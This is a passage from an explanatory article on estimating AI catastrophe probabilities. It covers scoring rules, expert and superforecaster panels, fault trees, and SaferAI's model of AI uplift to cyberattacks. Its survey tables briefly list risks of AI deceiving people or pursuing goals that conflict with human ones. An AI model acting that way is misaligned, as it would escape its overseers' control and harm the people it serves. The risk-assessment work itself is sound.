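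Take a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is 0.1%. Under the Brier score, they lose 0.01² = 0.0001 if the event doesn't happen and 0.99² = 0.9801 if it does. The expected penalty is

0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9801 = 0.001080

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1%. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says 1% has an expected penalty of 0.00108 per question, and one who correctly says 0.1% has an expected penalty of 0.000999. The tenfold error raises the expected penalty by 0.000081. Under the log score, the forecaster who says 1% receives a penalty of 0.01005 if nothing happens and 4.605 if the event occurs, which averages 0.0146. The forecaster who says 0.1% averages 0.0079, so the error raises the expected penalty by about 0.007.

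The two rules use different units, so comparing 0.00008 with 0.007 directly means little. It is fairer to compare each number with the penalty that the same rule gives an everyday mistake, such as saying 60% when the true probability is 50%.

| Truth | Forecast | Expected extra Brier penalty | Expected extra log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.007 |
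| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 0.082 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.0001 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, overstating a 0.1% risk as 1% incurs less than a hundredth of the penalty for overstating a 50% risk as 60%. Under the log score, it incurs about a third. MacKay (2025) explains the difference in *Who has the best probabilities?* For a small error, the expected penalty is half the squared error multiplied by a sensitivity factor. This factor is 2 at every probability for the Brier score. For the log score it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 for a true probability of 50% and about 1,000 for 0.1%.

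In a tournament that mixes ordinary and very unlikely events, a forecaster scored with the Brier score can answer zero to every question whose true probability is 0.1% and lose only a millionth of a point per question on average. Forecasters therefore have little reason to work out whether a catastrophe has a 1% or a 0.1% chance, although an insurer would charge ten times as much to cover the more likely one. For this reason, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the log score for such tournaments.

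The log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. Some people think this is right, because a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome also loses everything. An organiser can forbid answers of exactly zero, but a few very confident mistakes can still decide the ranking. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had all forecast the same 21 world events, and found a correlation of only 0.15 between the rankings under the Brier and log scores. The forecaster who came third under the Brier score came last under the log score, because they had made extreme forecasts that turned out to be wrong. Merkle and Steyvers note that the rankings may differ less in larger groups.

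Another objection is that underestimating a catastrophe is a worse mistake than overestimating it, so forecasters should lose more for it. Karger and colleagues oppose adopting an improper rule to achieve this, because forecasters would have an incentive to exaggerate and readers would no longer know what the numbers meant. They prefer to collect honest forecasts and then let policymakers decide how much caution to apply. Some proper rules also treat the two outcomes differently. Under MacKay's rule for earthquakes, a forecaster's regular payment falls in proportion to the probability they state, and they also lose a logarithmic penalty if an earthquake happens. A forecaster who says 10% every day gives up a tenth of their pay. Saying one in a million would let them keep almost all of it, but they would lose heavily if an earthquake happened.

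No scoring rule can make up for a lack of events. Suppose one forecaster correctly gives a probability of 0.1% to each of 1,000 questions, and another gives each one in a million. If one event happens, the first forecaster wins under the log score, with a total penalty of 7.9 against 13.8. There is a 37% chance that none happens, and then the second forecaster wins under both rules.

### Scoring forecasts before the event

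Karger and colleagues want to score long-run forecasts without waiting decades for the answers. Their main proposal is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say. The organiser randomly divides people with good forecasting records into two teams. Each team forecasts, say, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and within days gets a score based on how close it comes to the other team's median answer.

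Asking two teams to predict each other's answers can encourage honest work. Each team knows little about the other except that it is skilled and also trying to get the answer right, so its best guess about the other's answer is whatever careful research suggests is true. This reasoning fails if the teams collude, or if each expects the other to use an easy rule. Karger and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which forecasters who predicted each other's answers were often as accurate as forecasters who predicted the events themselves. But those events had known outcomes, so the experiment can't show whether the method works for a catastrophe that nobody has observed.

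Teams may also agree because they share a mistake, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. This is a particular danger with very small probabilities. If skilled people tend to write 1% for anything very unlikely, each team will get its best score by writing 1%. The method would then reward the distortion the organiser wanted to remove.

Participants in the 2022 tournament also predicted other people's forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, those who predicted them best gave lower estimates of the risks. They may have been better judges in general. But someone with typical views can also predict others' forecasts well without any special skill, by assuming that others think as they do.

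Another approach is to ask short-run questions whose answers bear on the long-run one. A question about whether AI systems will pass a demanding test by 2030 is useful if people would change their estimate of a catastrophe depending on the result. Karger and colleagues measure this with an "evidence ratio". For an indicator A and a catastrophe X, it is

|mean p(X if A) − mean p(X if not A)| ÷ (average spread of the forecasts within each case)

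plus a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose forecasters on average give a catastrophe 10% if AI systems pass the test and 2% if they don't, and their answers typically vary by two percentage points within each case. The ratio is 8 ÷ 2, or about 4. For the result of a baseball game it would be close to zero. The indicator also has to be reasonably likely. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, but it is so improbable that asking about it will almost never teach anyone anything. Small naval clashes are much likelier, but barely change the long-run risk.

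Many of the short-run questions in the 2022 tournament failed to separate experts from superforecasters. Morris reports that the two groups often agreed about what would happen by 2030 but disagreed strongly about extinction by 2100. If both groups give an event the same probability, its outcome can't favour either of them. The Forecasting Research Institute has since tried to find better questions. In one project, it interviewed 24 people to build trees of linked questions about AI. In another, it brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to look for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds the most.

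Arithmetic limits how much the answer to any such question can raise a small probability. The sceptics in that group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. If a sceptic thinks a warning sign has a 10% chance of appearing, they can't consistently raise their estimate above 1.2% when it appears, because they would then have given a catastrophe preceded by the warning a higher chance than the 0.12% they gave to catastrophe in total. To move a sceptic much further, the organiser would have to ask about an event the sceptic considers very unlikely, which probably won't happen.

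Comparisons with familiar risks might make people's answers more stable. Morris proposes asking whether a catastrophe is more or less likely than, for example, being struck by lightning, and Pinsent suggests asking first for the order of magnitude and then for a more exact figure. Neither method requires people to start with a number like 0.0003%. But the public survey used a list of familiar risks, and the answers may have clustered around the items on it. Also, the lightning figure comes from counting deaths among millions of people, while respondents have to guess the probability of an AI catastrophe. Someone who can rank lightning, car crashes and plane crashes correctly may still not know where an AI catastrophe belongs in the list.

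Training could help forecasters see at once that 0.1% means 999 to 1 against, and check that their answers are consistent. People sometimes give a war within three years a lower probability than they gave for a single one of those years, which is impossible. They also sometimes give it a lower probability than the sum of their probabilities for each year, which is possible only if war could start in more than one of the years. Karger and colleagues also suggest practice in simulated worlds, where the organiser knows the true probabilities and can run the simulation as often as necessary. This would show whether a forecaster can distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, which is rarely possible to tell from real events.

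People are bad at applying skills learned in one subject to another, which limits how much training can help. Karger and colleagues concede this, citing a century of research on the problem. A forecaster could become excellent at judging rare events in a simulated pandemic without getting any better at judging AI. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since someone whose probabilities are all a thousand times too high can still give perfectly consistent answers.

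### How the 2022 forecasters have done so far

The 2022 tournament, which brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, offers the most direct evidence on whether people who forecast well in the short run have distinctive views about long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how the participants did on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. These questions covered AI benchmarks, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons.

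Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen. Predicting no change gets an excellent score on such questions but provides no information about the risk. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

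Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. On three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and on whether AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3% and experts gave 8.6%.

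If these were four independent events, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. But all four depended on how fast AI improved, so they are closer to one event than to four. Each question alone favours the experts by a factor of only two to four. The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters did on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, where both groups were too optimistic. Some of the experts' advantage on AI may therefore come from a general tendency to expect more change.

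The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100, including AI risk, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An organiser therefore can't settle the disagreement about AI by giving more weight to the people who have been right so far. The study measured accuracy on only 38 questions, so it could have missed a modest correlation, and most of the questions had nothing to do with whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

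Short-run scores may be uninformative here for another reason. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future, but their forecasts for the next few years looked much like everyone else's, so accuracy on the short-run questions couldn't distinguish them. The paper suggests that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when there is less chance of embarrassment. The pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that worried people expect the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet.

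The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, and the groups disagree on a few of them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91.

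## What expert panels have estimated for AI catastrophes

The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament have been about equally accurate so far, but they disagreed about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. For the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2030, the medians were 0.35% among experts and 0.01% among superforecasters.

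According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants in the two groups had incentives to write persuasive arguments as well as to forecast accurately. They worked in teams for months, exchanging written reasons and revising their forecasts, but the final medians stayed close to the initial ones. One superforecaster thought the discussions had stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. The organisers had spread the discussions over 59 questions, although a few disagreements mattered most, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

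Some of the gap came from different expectations about AI progress. In a separate survey, the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, arrives by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to about 1%. That is still a third of the experts' figure, which didn't assume any arrival date. The groups must therefore also have disagreed about how dangerous such AI would be.

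The two groups also differed in their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a major concern. Among the experts, 42% had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background reading listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, and four of them were exactly 5%, which may have anchored participants who were unsure. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their forecasts are mainly of historical interest.

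### The 2026 forecasts of a smaller disaster

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a chosen group of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy specialists. The institute also surveys superforecasters. The 62% median for an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 comes from the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The last column of the table converts each median to a constant yearly rate.

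| Group | Median chance by 2050 | Equivalent chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62% | 3.9% |
| Superforecasters | 70% | 4.8% |
| General public | 35% | 1.7% |

Superforecasters were the more worried group this time. But this event is millions of times smaller than extinction, so their answer doesn't show that the 2022 disagreement has ended.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and next most often from military systems. Fewer expected it to come from transport accidents or from people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

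The institute also asked when the event would happen, assuming it does. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

| Period | Chance that the first event falls in it | Chance per year, if none has happened yet |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 to 2031 | 15.5% | 3.0% |
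| 2032 to 2035 | 15.5% | 4.9% |
| 2036 to 2050 | 31% | 3.9% |

A rate of 3% to 4% a year therefore fits both the next few years and the whole period. The calculation assumes that "by 2031" includes all of 2031, that the rate is constant within each period, and that respondents took the timing question to be about an event before 2050. If they also considered later events, the early rates would be higher.

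It also assumes that multiplying the median answers to two questions gives the median of the experts' own products, which is not always true. Suppose three experts give the event a 20%, 62% and 90% chance of happening by 2050. If it does happen by then, they think the chance that it happens by 2035 is 80%, 50% and 20%, respectively. The medians are 62% and 50%, and their product is 31%. But the experts' own probabilities of the event by 2035 are 16%, 31% and 18%, so the true median is 18%. An analyst therefore has to multiply each expert's numbers before taking the median.

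### The death of a tenth of humanity

For an AI catastrophe of this size, the institute asked for separate forecasts under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both intellectual and physical tasks. These are the experts' medians:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
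| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold.

Neither column is a forecast of what will happen. Someone who wants one has to decide how likely each scenario is. If rapid progress has a 30% chance and slow progress 70%, the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 is about 0.36%, almost the same as the experts' 0.35% in 2022. With a 60% chance of rapid progress it would be about 0.63%. So the two surveys can't tell us whether experts have become more worried without knowing how much rapid progress they expect. (This also treats medians as if they came from one person, and leaves out any scenario between the two.)

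In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about what happens after the first disasters. Some expected smaller events to frighten governments into imposing protective rules long before a tenth of humanity was at risk. If they are right, a high chance of the 50-death event is compatible with a very low chance of the largest one, and may even help keep that chance low.

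The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median by 2100 was 15%, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute calculated AI's share of the total for each respondent, and the median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. It isn't always clear which catastrophes to attribute to AI. If a terrorist group uses a chatbot to help design a virus, some people will count the pandemic as an AI catastrophe and others won't. Respondents who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming involved in every way a catastrophe could happen, while those who gave it a small share saw war and disease as substantial risks in their own right.

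### Forecasts of cybercrime losses

Cybercrime was the one subject in this wave on which experts forecast losses in dollars, and the answers will arrive soon. People reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. The experts' median forecasts were:

| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
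| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

By 2031, losses are 52% higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Many respondents thought deception would be a main driver, through deepfakes and automated, personalised messages.

Reported cybercrime losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. The experts' median forecasts imply slower growth until 2031, at 14% a year if AI progress is slow and 22% if it is rapid enough for AI to equal the best humans by 2030. The experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as better defences or the difficulty of sustaining rapid growth from a larger base. But they also gave a one-in-four chance that losses under rapid progress would reach at least $93 billion in 2031, which would require growth of about 28% a year. An insurer who extended the recent trend would get a figure close to $93 billion.

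These forecasts cover all cybercrime reported to the FBI, whether or not the criminals used AI.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much higher probabilities in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the paper on the MIT survey whose thresholds appeared in the first section. Between September and November 2025, they ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. It covered 24 risks, including loss of privacy, fraud and AI-assisted weapons. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm the risk might cause by September 2030.

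The top level, "catastrophic", covers more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses, as well as outcomes such as infrastructure collapse across several countries, the global collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, so any one of these outcomes is enough for a "catastrophic" rating.

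Experts gave estimates under two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments keep their existing practices and add no further protections against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the mean probability of a catastrophic outcome for the five risks with the highest published figures under business as usual.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
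|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and wealth | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual. With mitigations, they still gave all 24 at least a 5% chance. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, but this measures only how much the average estimate might change with a different sample of similar experts.

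The 5% floor in particular is open to doubt. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, for which the severity scale had no category. Several experts wrote that their ratings of this risk reflected confusion about the question, yet it also got at least 5%. People dividing 100 points among five boxes may put a few in the last box because it's there. Environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations, had the fewest raters, at 34.

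### What 24 risks of 5% add up to

A reader might conclude that a catastrophe is very likely if there are 24 ways for it to happen, each with a chance of at least 5%. Taking each chance as exactly 5%, the probability that at least one happens is, if they are independent,

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 71%

If the 24 catastrophes always happen together, the probability of at least one is 5%. In an intermediate case, a common shock has a 2.5% chance of triggering all of them, and the remaining half of each risk is independent.

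| How the risks are related | At least one happens | All 24 happen | Average number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 71% | practically never | 1.2 |
| Half of each risk comes from a common shock | 48% | 2.5% | 1.2 |
| Always together | 5% | 5% | 1.2 |

The average number of catastrophes is the same in every row, because it depends only on the individual probabilities.

Saeri and colleagues didn't ask experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. Some of the risks also overlap by definition. If an AI system helps someone build a biological weapon, the same deaths could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. A race between developers is dangerous mostly because it makes other risks on the list more likely. And since experts rated only the risks they knew about, we can't learn from their answers how all the risks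 relate to one another.

The panel's answers set a lower limit on the chance of at least one catastrophe, because that chance can't be smaller than the chance of the most likely one. If the panel's averages are right, the limit is 12% with mitigations and 21.5% under business as usual.

### Why the panels disagree

The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by September 2030 from a single kind of risk. The rough timetable above puts the LEAP experts' estimate at only 15.5% by the end of 2031 for any AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. If the Delphi rate continued until 2050, the chance would reach about 70%, compared with LEAP's 62% for an event with a much lower threshold for deaths. The two panels' estimates can't both be right if they are about the same kind of event.

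The LEAP and Delphi estimates probably aren't directly comparable. LEAP asked about an event, while the Delphi question asked how much harm a risk would cause over five years, so an expert could reasonably add up small losses. At least one expert did, arguing that even with mitigations it would be hard to keep the cost of discrimination by AI below $20 billion a year, which comes to $100 billion over five years. Cybercrime losses could also reach that total. Filling in the missing years of LEAP's slow-progress forecast with straight lines gives about $170 billion in losses reported to the FBI between 2026 and 2030, and AI would have to be responsible for only three-fifths of that to reach $100 billion. The Delphi definition also includes outcomes with no death toll or price, such as a global loss of privacy, that LEAP's event leaves out.

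The surveys also treat human responses differently. The Delphi study's "business as usual" scenario rules out new protections, even if an expert thinks they are very likely, while LEAP's respondents had to forecast them. The median expert and the median superforecaster in LEAP each gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Someone who expects governments to step in could therefore consistently give a high probability in the Delphi study and a lower one in LEAP. The Delphi study's mitigation scenario is closer to a forecast, but Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so experts may have imagined very different policies.

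Recruitment probably matters as well. The Delphi researchers looked for specialists in AI risk, partly through a public self-nomination form. They could track invitations for two of their four recruitment channels, and 163 of the 826 people invited through those completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than their peers, and that experts may be most worried about the risks they specialise in. LEAP chose its members from a wider range of fields.

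Another difference is that Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few high estimates can pull up, while the institute reports medians. This matters because the Delphi experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the worst outcomes.

Finally, the Delphi researchers didn't specify how fast AI would improve, so each expert had to guess, and such guesses change quickly. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. The Delphi experts gave their final answers in November 2025, about six months before LEAP's ninth wave, so timing may have affected the difference between the two surveys. A similar rise in expectations would have narrowed that difference, though, because the later survey has the lower numbers.

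## Calculating a probability from the steps of a scenario

The panels in the previous section estimated the probability of a catastrophe as a whole. An analyst can also split the event into steps, estimate the probability of each, and calculate the probability of the whole event from those estimates. Nuclear engineers did this when they had almost no serious accidents to count. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

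The commission partly rejected the study's findings in 1979. But the engineers had also found that minor-looking events contributed more to the risk than the big failures regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such events. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, tells this history in the forum post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* to argue that even a poor first calculation can be useful.

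### Event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches into what could happen next. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends a dangerous dose 200 times a year. A software check misses 10% of these errors, and nurses miss 20% of the errors that get past the software. Each year, the software stops 180 errors, the nurses stop 16, and four reach patients.

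A fault tree starts from the final failure and works backwards to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each cause does not occur, then subtracts the product from 1. Both rules assume that the causes are independent.

Suppose a retailer orders its stock through an AI provider, with another provider as a backup, and wants to know the chance that both are down on its busiest day. The main provider's software has a 3% chance of failing that day and the backup's has a 2% chance. Each provider also rents computers from a cloud company, which has a 2% chance of failing.

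- Main provider down: 1 − 0.97 × 0.98 = 4.9%
- Backup down: 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 4.0%
- Both down: 0.049 × 0.040 = 0.2%

If both providers rent from the same cloud company, the last line is wrong. A single cloud failure would take down both, so the chance of losing both is about 2.1%, ten times higher. A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and the analyst gives each event a probability for every combination of its direct causes. Here one "cloud failure" event has arrows to both providers. The analyst can also use the network to update probabilities on new information. If the retailer learns that its main provider is down, the chance that the backup is down rises from 4% to about 42%, because a cloud failure may have caused the outage. With separate clouds it would stay at 4%.

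Jackson and colleagues point out that the classical methods assume engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor but much less so for a general-purpose AI system.

### SaferAI's method, step by step

In December 2025, SaferAI published a six-step method for estimating risks from AI and applied it to cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues describe the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

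The first step is to choose scenarios. The researchers combined types of attacker, target and attack into 560 possibilities, then cut these to nine with the help of four cybersecurity experts. The simplest is an amateur who tricks a small firm into paying a false invoice, and the most sophisticated is espionage by a leading state's best hackers. The seven in between are data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks.

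The second step is to split each scenario into four factors:

expected annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of getting through each stage of the attack. The researchers include a stage only if failing at it would ruin the whole attack.

The third step is to estimate the harm without AI. For ransomware against small companies, the researchers assumed ten criminal groups making 200 attempts each per year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success:

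10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Most of the damage is the cost of recovery, at $650,000. The rest is the ransom, which averages $165,000 per victim because the researchers assume that 30% of victims pay $550,000. To check the total, they calculated that the gangs would earn about $210,000 per member before costs, which seemed plausible. They also tested whether an expert reviewer was paying attention by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This is reassuring about large errors, but there was only one reviewer, and he might have missed smaller ones.

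The fourth step is to choose measurements of AI ability that could indicate how much AI helps attackers. The researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench is built on 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. For each factor, the researchers used whichever benchmark fit better, although sometimes neither fit well. For example, they used Cybench to estimate how AI affects ransom payments, partly because it includes encryption puzzles, but conceded that payments probably have little to do with either benchmark.

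The fifth step is to estimate the "uplift", meaning the increase in risk when attackers use AI. The researchers rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick five. For each task, they ask experts what value a factor would take if that were the hardest task an AI system could reliably solve. The answers give a curve that relates benchmark scores to the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Once a company publishes a new system's score, an analyst can read the corresponding risk from the curve without asking the experts again. The estimates assume that attackers have complete access to the AI system and that defenders don't improve their defences in response.

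The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. In each of 100,000 runs, the computer picks one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges. One run might give 14 groups, 180 attempts each, a 4% chance of success and $0.9 million of damage per success, which comes to $91 million. Together, the results form a distribution of total damage. Taking all the factors in a run from the same expert keeps a pessimist's high estimates together, so the distribution is wider than if the computer mixed experts.

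This distribution shows how unsure the experts are about the *average* annual harm. Unlike the exceedance curve from the first section, it doesn't show how losses vary from year to year. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably underestimates risks with heavy tails and recommend modelling the tails separately. The curves they fit to damage also have a maximum that no draw can exceed, even though the worst losses may be larger than anything the experts considered.

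The $102 million ransomware total also differs from a catastrophic loss because it comes from about 128 successful attacks on separate small companies, and ordinary insurance could cover those losses. The sabotage scenarios are closer to a catastrophe, since one successful attack on a large electricity network could do billions of dollars of damage.

### The human panel and the simulated one

Estimating even one scenario takes a lot of expert time. The ransomware model has ten factors, so with five benchmark tasks per factor, an expert would have to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds and give a written reason for every one. To save time, the researchers skipped factors that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited took part, following the IDEA protocol.

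For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they told to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. They also ran it on the ransomware scenario to compare its answers with the human panel's.

The simulated panel's probability estimates were on average within 6% of the human panel's and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because the method multiplies these factors, the gaps compound. In some cases, the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was more than ten times the simulated panel's.

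This suggests that the results for the other eight scenarios could be too low, as Murray and colleagues say, but the humans' estimates may instead have been too high. The humans made some odd mistakes. One estimated that a factor's value with AI would be a third of its value without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts were also inconsistent. They sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, although they had been told that an AI system that could solve the harder task could also solve the easier ones.

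### How well language models estimate

Nobody knows how many ransomware gangs a better AI system would attract, so comparing the panels can't show which was right. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels on quantities with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the other systems' scores, and asked it to estimate the hidden score.

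Estimates from panels built on two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other systems' scores was off by 12 to 20 points. The panels did far worse when the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks. On two of the three benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true scores was negative when the names were hidden and above 0.9 when the panels had all the information. Most of the improvement came from revealing which AI system each score belonged to.

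The panels were much worse at estimating their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as calibrated. SaferAI's simulation uses ranges of this sort as input, so the spread of its results could be too narrow even where the central estimates are good.

A missing benchmark score is also easy to estimate, because the panel can see the scores of many similar systems. There are no comparable figures for the damage from an attack that has never happened. When Lorenz and Fritz compared simulated panels with human ones on three real studies, the two differed most on open-ended counts and long-range predictions.

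Speed is a clearer advantage. Lorenz and Fritz found that one persistent gap between human and simulated estimates of ransomware risk arose because the question didn't make clear what to assume. They clarified it, ran the panel again and got consistent answers, which would have taken weeks with people. But five simulated panelists based on one language model share its training and probably most of its errors, so their agreement is weak evidence. In SaferAI's study, their estimates varied less than the humans' did, and a second round made little difference.

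### The estimated increase in harm

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected harm. The increase was largest for the amateur's invoice fraud, because AI can write convincing personal emails and collect information about victims. AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks would increase the harm much further. Murray and colleagues found no general pattern in which kind of attacker benefits most, and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

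In the remaining two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI seemed to *reduce* the harm. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Part of the decrease, though, is probably a side effect of the arithmetic. For quantities, the researchers calculate the average from the lowest possible value a, the most likely value m and the highest possible value b:

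average = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

The average damage is $0.8 million when the lowest value is $0.2 million, the most likely is $0.6 million and the highest is $2.2 million. Suppose a simulated expert thinks AI makes no difference and repeats the most likely value of $0.6 million, but gives a narrower range of $0.4 million to $0.8 million. The average drops to $0.6 million, so the expected harm falls by a quarter. The researchers noticed that the simulated experts often narrowed skewed ranges like this.

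For ransomware against small companies, the published simulation gives the following expected annual harm. It uses the simulated panel's estimates.

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| AI that solves both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

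Better AI roughly doubles the most likely value, but the 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th in the first row and about 100 times in the second. A regulator with a limit of $500 million a year couldn't tell from either row whether the risk was acceptable. The human panel was even less certain, with a longer tail of high values.

The most likely value in the first row happens to be almost the same as the $102 million calculated without AI, but comparing the two doesn't show AI's effect. The $102 million is a simple product of best guesses, and the most likely value of a skewed distribution can be far below its average.

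### Hidden dependence between steps

Suppose an attack has five steps and an analyst gives each a 30% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%.

Now suppose the analyst doesn't know how capable the attacker's AI system is. There is an equal chance that it is weak, which makes every step 10% likely, or strong, which makes every step 50% likely. Each step still has a 30% chance on average, but the chance of completing all five is

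½ × 0.1⁵ + ½ × 0.5⁵ ≈ 1.6%

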